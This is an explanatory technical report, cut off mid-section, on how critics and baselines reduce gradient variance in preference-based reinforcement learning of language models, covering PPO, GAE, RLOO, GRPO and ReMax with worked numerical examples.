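# Critics for Variance Reduction in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

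## What is a critic, and where does it sit in preference-based fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to produce responses that people prefer. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure built on human judgements rates them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Many versions of this procedure also train a second model, called a critic or value function, which predicts the finished response's score from the prompt and the part of the response written so far. The optimiser then uses the difference between the actual score and the prediction. If a response scores 0.4, the optimiser makes the choices that produced it more probable when the critic predicted 0.2, and less probable when it predicted 0.9.

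In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, or actor. For a language model, the policy is the probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. A critic, as this report uses the term, outputs only numbers. Some papers instead use the word for a model that writes comments on another model's answers.

### One pass through the training loop

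OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for most later work. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example responses, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on those responses with supervised learning (about 13,000 prompts). The contractors then ranked alternative responses to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that assigns a score to a response (33,000 prompts). The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts but no new human labels, because the reward model scored the responses.

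Each pass through that last stage begins when the training program draws a prompt, such as a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. The policy samples a complete response, known as a rollout, and the reward model scores the prompt and response with a single number. A frozen copy of the starting model computes how probable the same text would have been before training, and the program uses this to penalize drift. The program then subtracts the critic's predictions from the observed results. The difference, called the advantage, is how much better the policy's choices turned out than the critic predicted. A gradient step raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. Another gradient step moves the critic's predictions closer to the observed results, and the loop repeats with the updated policy.

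So four networks take part: the policy, its frozen starting copy, the reward model and the critic. Only the policy goes into use afterwards.

### How a preference becomes a score

Researchers usually ask people for comparisons because absolute grades are unreliable. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that labelers' scores drifted as the samples changed. Comparisons need a model that turns choices into numbers, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model from statistics. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ at

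$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training the reward model minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected choices, where $y_w$ is the response the labeler picked and $y_l$ is the other response. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Shuffling these pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they processed all pairs from a prompt together.

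The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, and the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. The comparisons therefore do not determine whether a score of 0.5 on one prompt is better or worse than 0.5 on another. Developers fix an overall zero by convention (Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0), but the level for each prompt stays partly arbitrary, and a critic has to learn those levels too.

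The labels are also noisy. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of held-out labelers with 69.6% accuracy.

Reward models are one of several sources of scores. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these sources into models learned from preference data, rules with an automatic test, and language models acting as judges. The meaning of a critic's prediction depends on which source supplies the scores.

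| Reward | How the score arises | What the critic has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | A network fitted to pairwise choices returns a number | An average score, on a scale with no natural zero |
| Binary verdict | A person or judge model accepts or rejects the response, or picks it over a rival | The chance of a favourable verdict |
| Judge with a rubric | A language model grades the response against written criteria | The average grade from that judge |
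| Checked reward | A program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs unit tests | The chance of passing |

The first three are preference-style rewards, which depend on somebody's taste or a model of it. Judge models also have their own biases, and Yang and colleagues list biases towards long answers and towards a particular position in the pair. A checked reward has a narrower meaning, and a correct test stays correct however far the policy moves, whereas a reward model can become less accurate. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers optimised policies against a reward model with increasing strength and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavy optimisation, higher reward model scores eventually went with summaries people liked less. A critic can therefore predict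 a preference-style reward very accurately even when that reward no longer reflects people's preferences, and improving the critic will not fix the reward.

### A response as a series of choices

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. For text generation, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Appending that token gives the next state, so the only randomness in generating a response comes from sampling the policy. The response is scored only after the last token, and all earlier tokens receive zero reward.

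The return is the total reward that follows from a given point in the response. Many reinforcement learning problems discount later rewards, but according to Yang and colleagues, nearly all language-model training frameworks do not. Without discounting, a 300-token response that scores 0.4 at the end has a return of 0.4 at every token. The score does not indicate which tokens were responsible for it.

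The drift penalty modifies this picture slightly. Its usual form uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the frozen starting model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the full reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

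Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's samples. They used $\beta = 0.1$ for summaries of news articles and $\beta = 0.03$ for summaries of Reddit posts. A response whose log-probability is 10 higher than under the starting model therefore loses 1 point, or one standard deviation, for news articles and 0.3 points for Reddit posts.

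The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few responses and keeps its outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it and rewarded positive sentiment, as scored by a classifier, the policy produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Since the logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, the penalty can be split into one term per token, which is how Ouyang and colleagues applied it. The return at a given token is then the final score minus the remaining per-token penalties.

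### From score to update

The update uses the policy gradient, the direction in parameter space that most increases the expected reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the common estimator as

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat A_t\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage at step $t$, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the sampled batch. For each sampled token, the formula takes the change in parameters that would make the token more probable, multiplies it by the advantage, and averages the results.

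Sampling responses is expensive, so one would like to take several gradient steps on the same batch. With the plain estimator this often produces destructively large changes. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method that the same paper introduced, deals with the problem by limiting how much any one token can gain. It tracks the ratio $\rho_t(\theta)$, which is a token's probability now divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and maximises

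$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value that did best in the paper's comparison, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage improves the objective until that probability has grown by 20%. Beyond that point the objective is flat and the token contributes no gradient. A token with a negative advantage likewise contributes no gradient once its probability has fallen by 20%. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, say to 0.5 for a token with a positive advantage, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the full gradient still pushes the probability back up.

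On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit. The size of that gap probably does not carry over to preference rewards. Manning's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of *The RLHF Book*, notes that typical language-model setups take only one gradient step per batch. The ratio is then still 1 and clipping often does nothing, which leaves the KL penalty as the main limit on how far the policy moves. Clipping compares the policy with the version that sampled the current batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the model before any reinforcement learning.

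### What the critic predicts and where it enters

The critic $V(s_t)$ estimates the expected return from state $s_t$ if the current policy writes the rest of the response. Training uses this estimate after scoring and before the gradient step, to calculate the advantage $\hat A_t$. In the simplest case, the advantage is the observed return minus $V(s_t)$. PPO implementations usually compute it with Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), which can also use the critic's predictions for later states.

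Suppose, with invented numbers and no KL penalty, that the critic predicts a score of 0.2 from the career prompt alone. Its prediction rises to 0.5 after two good suggestions and falls to 0.1 after a weak third one, and the finished response scores 0.4. The first token of the response gets an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2. The first token of the weak suggestion gets 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the first token after that suggestion, where the response recovers, gets 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3. The tokens get different advantages even though the response has only one score, but whether those differences are informative depends on how accurate the critic's predictions are.

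To train the critic, PPO minimises the squared error $(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}})^2$ between its prediction and a target computed from the rollouts. The target depends on what the current policy tends to write, so it changes throughout training, whereas the reward model normally stays frozen during this stage. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes Hugging Face's reproduction of the code that OpenAI released for the 2019 experiments. In that code, both networks take the prompt and response together and output one number per token. The program keeps only the reward model's number at the last token but uses the critic's numbers throughout the response.

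In that code, the critic was a "value head", a small extra output layer on the policy network with all its weights initialized to zero. Sharing a network saves memory, but training the critic then changes the policy's parameters too. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that a fully separate critic avoided partially destroying the pretrained policy early in training. Its critic started as a copy of the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues also started a separate critic from a reward model, choosing one with 6 billion parameters after finding that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was unstable. All three systems used preference rewards.

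### Accuracy, calibration, ECE and the Brier score

Later sections cover whether a critic improves the trained model's accuracy and whether the probabilities involved are trustworthy. Calibration is the agreement between probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Two common measures of calibration are expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. ECE sorts predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and observed frequency across bins, weighted by bin size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower values are better for both.

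For example, a model might give ten answers, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6, and get three right in each group. Accuracy is then 0.6 in both groups, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first and 0 in the second, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. For the Brier score, the first group contributes 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 and the second contributes 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20, so the score is (1.65 + 1.20) / 10 = 0.285.

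If the model instead assigns 0.6 to all ten answers, its accuracy is still 60%. The ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24, even though the confidences no longer distinguish between answers. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities are useful. A model that assigned 1 to the six right answers and 0 to the four wrong ones would also have an ECE of 0, but its Brier score would be 0 too.

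These measures can apply to the policy's confidence in its answers or to the critic's predictions. They apply directly to the critic's predictions only when the reward is 0 or 1, as with a binary verdict or a checked answer. A predicted reward-model score of 0.4 would first have to be converted into a probability.

### From PPO to critic-free methods and partly back

Researchers first used human preferences as rewards for simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues applied this approach to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using PPO as the optimiser. With 5,000 human comparisons, their policy for descriptive text beat the original model in 86% of evaluations. Three years later, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. Both projects trained a critic, but they compared their models with ones trained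 without preference rewards or a critic, so we can't tell from either result how much the critic contributed.

Early RLHF mostly used PPO with a critic, which requires more memory and makes training more complex. Critic-free methods instead sample several responses to the same prompt and compare each with the others. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the other responses from each response's reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the mean of the whole group and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. According to the Manning chapter, GRPO became popular for reasoning tasks after the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. R1's gains in mathematics came from rewards based on checking answers, so its success is weak evidence on whether a critic is unnecessary when the reward is a noisy preference score.

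Some newer methods have returned to using critics. VAPO, a 2025 method for reasoning tasks, reinstated a learned value function, again with checked rewards, and other researchers have argued that actor-critic training has benefits on tasks with many steps. PPO also remains a standard reference point. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a replacement for PPO's clipping, still describes PPO as a method with a learned value function. But Yang and colleagues found in their 2026 survey that critic-free policy gradients dominate current practice, and that methods that rely on a critic's intermediate predictions remain largely unexplored for language models.

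## How does subtracting a predicted value make updates steadier?

PPO, RLOO and GRPO all subtract a baseline from a response's score before the gradient step. This leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the choice being evaluated, and a good baseline makes individual updates vary much less around that average. The same algebra applies whether the score comes from a reward model, a judge or a checked answer, but how much a particular baseline helps depends on the reward. Recent measurements of this for language models come mostly from mathematics problems with checked answers.

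### Where the noise comes from

For one prompt $x$, the expected reward $J(\theta)$ is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(x,y)$ over all possible responses $y$. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

A training program can estimate the gradient of expected reward by sampling a response and multiplying the gradient of its log-probability by its reward. This estimate is correct on average. The method is called REINFORCE and is the earliest policy-gradient method.

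A gradient estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong for a single batch. Suppose a reward model scores every response to some prompt between 5 and 6. Each sampled response then contributes a large update that raises its own probability, although only the small differences between scores show which responses are better. Long responses make the problem worse, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Optimal Token Baseline* that the noise in this sum's gradient grows with length like a random walk, while one noisy final score multiplies every term.

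A token cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the program can reduce variance without a baseline by multiplying each token's gradient by the return from that token onwards instead of by the total reward. This takes little extra computation, but when the preference score arrives after the last token, it removes only the drift penalties on earlier tokens.

### Why the average update stays the same

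With $G_t$ for the return from token $t$ onwards and $b(s_t)$ for the baseline, the estimator becomes

$$\hat g = \sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(G_t - b(s_t)\big).$$

To see what the baseline contributes, fix a state $s$ and average over the tokens the policy might choose there:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

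The probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to 1, so raising some of them lowers others by the same total amount. Subtracting the same number from the return of every possible token therefore does not change the expected update. This holds in every state, so it also holds for the sum over the response.

The proof does not require the baseline to be accurate. A critic that predicts poorly makes updates noisier when used as a baseline, but the average update still points in the right direction.

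The proof requires that $b$ stay the same whichever token the policy picks. The baseline may use the prompt, the tokens written so far, the position in the response, and anything statistically independent of the chosen token given those, such as the score of a separately sampled response. It may not use the token itself or anything after it. In the extreme case, a network that reads the finished response and predicts its score perfectly would make every advantage zero, and the policy would learn nothing. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* because they predict the baseline from the policy's internal activations while it writes a response. They sample two responses per prompt and use the activations from each to predict the baseline for the other.

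In preference training, the KL penalty puts the policy's own log-probability inside the reward, so the reward depends on $\theta$. Differentiating the reward adds the term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$ to the gradient. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, observe that this term is zero by the same identity. It is therefore correct to treat the penalty as an ordinary part of the reward, as is usually done.

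### Two prompts, three baselines

The variance of the gradient estimate $\hat g$ is $\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 - \|\nabla J\|^2$. The baseline affects only the first term, because the true gradient $\nabla J$ is the same for every valid baseline. If the log-probability gradient has roughly the same length for every response, the first term is proportional to the mean squared advantage.

Suppose the reward is either 1 or 0, for example because a judge accepts or rejects each response, and two prompts appear equally often. The policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 on the easy prompt and 0.1 on the hard one.

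| Baseline | Easy prompt: success / failure | Hard prompt: success / failure | Mean squared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 / 0 | +1 / 0 | 0.5 |
| Overall mean, 0.5 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +0.5 / −0.5 | 0.25 |
| True value of each prompt | +0.1 / −0.9 | +0.9 / −0.1 | 0.09 |

With no baseline, the squared advantage is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so it averages 0.5 when half of all responses succeed. Subtracting the overall mean makes every advantage 0.5 in size, which lowers the average square to 0.25. Subtracting each prompt's true value lowers it to 0.09. The easy prompt succeeds 90% of the time, which gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, and the hard prompt, which succeeds 10% of the time, gives the same by symmetry.

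Subtracting the overall mean removes 0.25, the square of the average reward. Subtracting each prompt's own value removes a further 0.16, the variance of the success rate between prompts. The remaining 0.09 comes from chance in sampling the response, and no baseline that depends only on the prompt can remove it. A perfect critic would leave only this 0.09, and a real one adds its own mean squared error to it.

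Using the true values as baselines also makes the advantages more sensible. A rare success on the hard prompt then has nine times the advantage of a routine success on the easy one, whereas the two advantages are equal when the baseline is the overall mean.

When the true gradient is small relative to the noise, the number of responses needed for a given precision is proportional to the mean squared advantage. Subtracting the true values would then cut that number to 18% of what is needed without a baseline. The assumption of a relatively small gradient seems realistic. In *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with checked answers and estimated the gradient noise at more than 10,000 times the squared signal.

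The same arithmetic applies to a judge's binary verdict. With reward-model scores, the differences between prompts may carry no information, because training on comparisons leaves each prompt's score level partly arbitrary. If a reward model happens to score every response to one prompt 3 points higher, subtracting that prompt's value removes all 3 points from the advantage, while subtracting the overall mean leaves most of them in.

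### The baseline with the lowest variance

The value function is a good baseline but not generally the best one. For a single prompt, write $S$ for the gradient of the whole response's log-probability. The quantity to minimise is $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2\|S\|^2]$, which is a quadratic in $b$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|S\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2\big]}.$$

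The variance-minimizing baseline $b^*$ is an average reward that gives more weight to responses with long gradients, because longer gradients amplify errors in the baseline more. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) proved the corresponding result for general decision problems in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*. They also showed that any other baseline adds variance equal to its squared distance from $b^*$, weighted by the squared gradient length.

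If gradient length and reward are uncorrelated, $b^*$ is the expected reward, which is the value function. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the value function as the best baseline by assuming that gradient length and reward are independent, and describes the result as almost optimal. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022), however, calls using the value function as the baseline a heuristic "with seemingly little formal justification".

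The assumption can fail badly, as an example with only two possible actions shows. Suppose a policy picks action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1. A scores 1, B scores 0, and the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of A. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B, and the true policy gradient is 0.09.

- With the value 0.9 as the baseline, A gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and B gives −0.9 × −0.9 = 0.81. The variance is 0.0576.
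- With no baseline, A gives 0.1 and B gives 0. The variance is 0.0009.
- With $b^* = 0.1$, both actions give exactly 0.09, and the variance is zero.

In this example, subtracting the exact value function makes the update 64 times noisier than using no baseline. The rare action has by far the longer gradient, but the value function mostly reflects the common action's reward. In a response of several hundred tokens, no single rare choice dominates the total like this, so the added noise is probably much smaller. But Li and colleagues found that gradient lengths differ widely between responses to the same prompt.

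Two recent methods try to exploit this. Huang and colleagues extend the formula to rewards with a KL penalty:

$$b^*(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2\Big(r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)\Big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2\big]}.$$

In practice, the baseline is estimated from the other responses to the same prompt. The ratio of gradient noise to squared signal was 13,400 with this baseline, compared with 14,300 for GRPO, 16,300 for ReMax, 16,700 for RLOO and 17,400 for PPO with a learned critic. The improvement in accuracy was less clear. At a fixed learning rate, the new baseline scored highest on all four mathematics benchmarks, but its lead over the best competitor ranged from 0.3 to 2.5 points, and the 2.5-point lead was equivalent to one problem on that test.

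Li and colleagues instead use a different baseline at each token position. Their weight for a response at position $t$ is the sum of squared gradient lengths over its tokens so far:

$$B_t^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G_t W_t]}{\mathbb{E}[W_t]}, \qquad W_t = \sum_{j\le t}\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_j\mid s_j)\|^2.$$

Computing these lengths exactly would take a separate backward pass for every token, so the method substitutes $1 - 2\pi(a_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$, where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This needs only probabilities the model has already produced. In a choice between two tokens, a token with probability 0.99 gets a weight of 0.0002, and one with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5. The substitution assumes that gradients spread evenly through the network, and the formula for $B_t^*$ is optimal only under the theorem's structural conditions.

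In their tests on mathematics with checked answers, an 8-billion-parameter model reached a peak score of 30.3% on the 2025 AIME problems with this position-dependent baseline, compared with 25.3% for GRPO and 24.4% for RLOO. A version with one weighted baseline per response reached 30.1%, so most of the gain came from weighting by gradient length. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could run Python code, the position-dependent baseline did better by a wider margin, 28.1% against 21.2%. Groups of 4 responses performed about as well as groups of 32 and used roughly two-thirds fewer tokens.

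Both formulas apply unchanged to preference rewards. The size of the gain may differ, however, because it depends on how strongly scores correlate with gradient length, and a reward model's scores could correlate with it quite differently than correctness does. Li and colleagues also did not run a comparison with a learned critic.

### GAE and the use of later predictions

So far the critic has supplied only the number to subtract from the observed return. It can also stand in for part of that return, which is called bootstrapping. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine the two uses in one formula. It starts from the change in the critic's prediction over a single step, plus any reward received in that step:

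$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models, and the value after the last token is 0. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later changes in the prediction stop counting. At the two ends, with $\gamma = 1$,

$$\lambda = 0:\quad \hat A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad\qquad \lambda = 1:\quad \hat A_t = G_t - V(s_t).$$

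At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and only the baseline remains. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage is the immediate change in the critic's prediction, and the actual score enters directly only at the last token.

The career-advice response from the previous section shows the difference. Treating each part of the response as one step gives these advantages:

| Part of the response | Change in prediction | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
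|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good suggestions | 0.2 → 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.175 | +0.2 |
| Weak third suggestion | 0.5 → 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.25 | −0.1 |
| Recovery to the final score | 0.1 → 0.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the recovery offsets most of the blame for the weak suggestion, while at $\lambda = 0$ the later text doesn't affect that blame.

Bootstrapping lowers variance, and the numbers from the two-prompt example can be used to measure the reduction. Suppose a single prompt has a value of 0.5, and the policy begins its response with one of two equally likely openings. The probability of a favourable verdict is 0.9 after the good opening and 0.1 after the bad one. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage of an opening is the verdict minus 0.5, so its mean square is 0.25. With $\lambda = 0$ and an accurate critic, the advantage is always +0.4 for the good opening and −0.4 for the bad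 one, so its mean square is 0.16. The difference of 0.09 comes from randomness in the rest of the response and carries no information about the opening.

Setting $\lambda$ below 1 can bias the updates because they then rely on $V(s_{t+1})$, which depends on the token the policy has just chosen. It is therefore not a baseline, and the proof above does not cover it. Suppose the critic mixes up the two openings, predicting 0.3 after the good one and 0.7 after the bad one. At $\lambda = 0$ the good opening always gets −0.2 and the bad one +0.2, and sampling more responses only makes the policy learn the mistake more reliably. At $\lambda = 1$ the mistaken predictions enter only as baselines for later tokens, where they add noise but leave the average update correct. Schulman and colleagues consider bias a worse problem than variance because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited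 data.

Intermediate values of $\lambda$ reduce both effects, but in a long response even a value close to 1 relies heavily on the critic. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a single score at the end of 300 tokens, the score's weight in the first token's advantage is $0.95^{299}$, or about 0.0000002. Almost all the information about the outcome in that advantage then comes through the critic's predictions. Schulman and colleagues developed the method on simulated robots that receive rewards throughout an episode, so the values of $\lambda$ that worked there are a poor guide for responses with one score at the end.

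A discount $\gamma < 1$ also lowers variance, but it introduces bias by giving later rewards less weight. An exact value function removes the bias from $\lambda < 1$ but not this bias.

### Baselines without a critic

Critic-free methods estimate a prompt's value from other responses to it. For $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, let $\bar r$ be the mean reward and $\mathrm{std}(r)$ the standard deviation. One such method, ReMax, generates an extra response by always taking the most probable next token, and uses the reward of this greedy response, $r_{\text{greedy}}$, as the baseline. The example column assumes four rewards of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and a greedy response that scores 0.5.

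| Method | Advantage of response $i$ | Advantage of the 0.8 response | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | $r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j$ | +0.40 | Unbiased |
| GRPO, no division | $r_i - \bar r$ | +0.30 | Unbiased up to a constant factor |
| GRPO | $(r_i - \bar r)\,/\,\mathrm{std}(r)$ | +1.73 | Biased |
| ReMax | $r_i - r_{\text{greedy}}$ | +0.30 | Unbiased |

RLOO is unbiased because the other responses are independent of response $i$ given the prompt. In ReMax, the prompt and the current policy fully determine the greedy response, so its reward cannot depend on the sampled response.

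The group mean in GRPO includes the response's own reward, which breaks the condition in the proof. The effect is small, because $r_i - \bar r$ is exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, therefore describe the version without division by the standard deviation as proportional to an unbiased estimate. With four responses the factor is 0.75, which has the same effect on a plain gradient step as lowering the learning rate by 25%.

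Dividing by the standard deviation means the average update no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward, because the divisor changes from prompt to prompt. For a 0/1 reward and a large group, the divisor is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. This multiplies advantages by about 3.3 for prompts with success rates of 0.9 or 0.1, but by only 2 for prompts with a success rate of 0.5. For some tasks, the division also damages calibration. With reward-model scores, it removes information about how large the differences are. If the four rewards above were 0.08, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, the best response would still get an advantage of +1.73, although a difference of 0.04 might be negligible on the reward model's scale.

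Papers differ on whether to group PPO with the unbiased methods. Bereket and Leskovec list it as unbiased because they consider only $\lambda = 1$. Huang and colleagues exclude it from their proof, which assumes a single baseline per prompt and so does not cover GAE.

Group baselines are also noisy estimates of the true value. In the two-prompt example, the mean squared advantage under RLOO is $0.09 \times G/(G-1)$, which is 0.18 for two responses per prompt and about 0.10 for eight. Under ReMax it is 0.10 if the greedy response succeeds on the easy prompt and fails on the hard one. But on a prompt with a success rate of 0.5, ReMax's mean squared advantage is 0.5 whether or not the greedy response succeeds, twice the 0.25 that results from using the true value as the baseline.

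A larger group improves the baseline but leaves room for fewer prompts in the batch. Choi and colleagues express this cost for a batch of $B$ responses with $m$ responses per prompt:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\Sigma_b.$$

$\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of gradients among responses to the same prompt, and $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance of the average gradient between prompts. A better baseline can shrink only $\Sigma_w$, because each prompt's average gradient is the same under every valid baseline. For a fixed total number of responses and an equally good baseline, one response per prompt therefore gives the lowest variance. Choi and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with verifiable rewards, using baselines computed beforehand from separate responses. Eight responses per prompt gave noisier gradients than one, and the gap was larger when the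 prompts covered several domains. The formula also holds for preference rewards, and preference prompts are usually varied, which suggests that large groups add at least as much variance in preference training. A critic can supply a baseline even when each prompt has only one response.

### One advantage for the whole response

RLOO, GRPO and ReMax give every token of a response the same advantage. Bereket and Leskovec compare this to a bandit problem, a task with a single decision, which here is the choice of the complete response. If the career-advice response scores 0.4 and the other responses to the prompt average 0.3, RLOO gives every token an advantage of 0.1, so it makes the weak third suggestion more probable along with the two good ones.

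Such mistakes average out over many responses, because weak suggestions appear more often in low-scoring responses and so become less likely. The average update from an unbiased shared advantage is identical to the one from a critic with $\lambda = 1$. Sharing an advantage therefore doesn't bias what the policy learns about single tokens, but the policy needs more responses to learn it.

A critic with $\lambda = 1$ reduces the need for some of those responses because its baseline changes with the text generated so far. In the example with two openings, a shared baseline of 0.5 gives every token after the opening a mean squared advantage of 0.25. A critic that takes the opening into account subtracts 0.9 or 0.1 instead, which lowers the mean squared advantage to 0.09, the same as for two separate prompts. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 also removes noise from the advantage of the opening itself,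 but introduces the bias described above.

Differences in advantage between tokens do not always reflect the text. The baseline of Li and colleagues changes with position, but at a given position, such as token 100, it is the same for every response to a prompt, regardless of the text so far. A baseline must depend on the partial response to distinguish a response that has begun well from one that has begun badly.

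## Is variance a real problem when rewards come from preferences?

Variance is a real problem when rewards come from preferences, but a critic can reduce only part of it. A preference score can push an update in the wrong direction because the policy happened to sample an unusually good or bad response, because the reward model scored that response wrongly, or because the people who supplied the comparisons disagreed. A critic can reduce the noise from sampling, but it doesn't remove the effects of reward-model errors or disagreement, because these are already part of the score it learns to predict.

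### Sampling luck, reward-model error and disagreement

Suppose that a perfect model of people's average preferences would give a response the score $r^*(x,y)$, and that the actual reward model gives $\hat r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + e(x,y)$, where $e$ is its error. A valid baseline $b$ leaves the average update unchanged, so with or without a critic that average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r - b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r^*] + \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[e].$$

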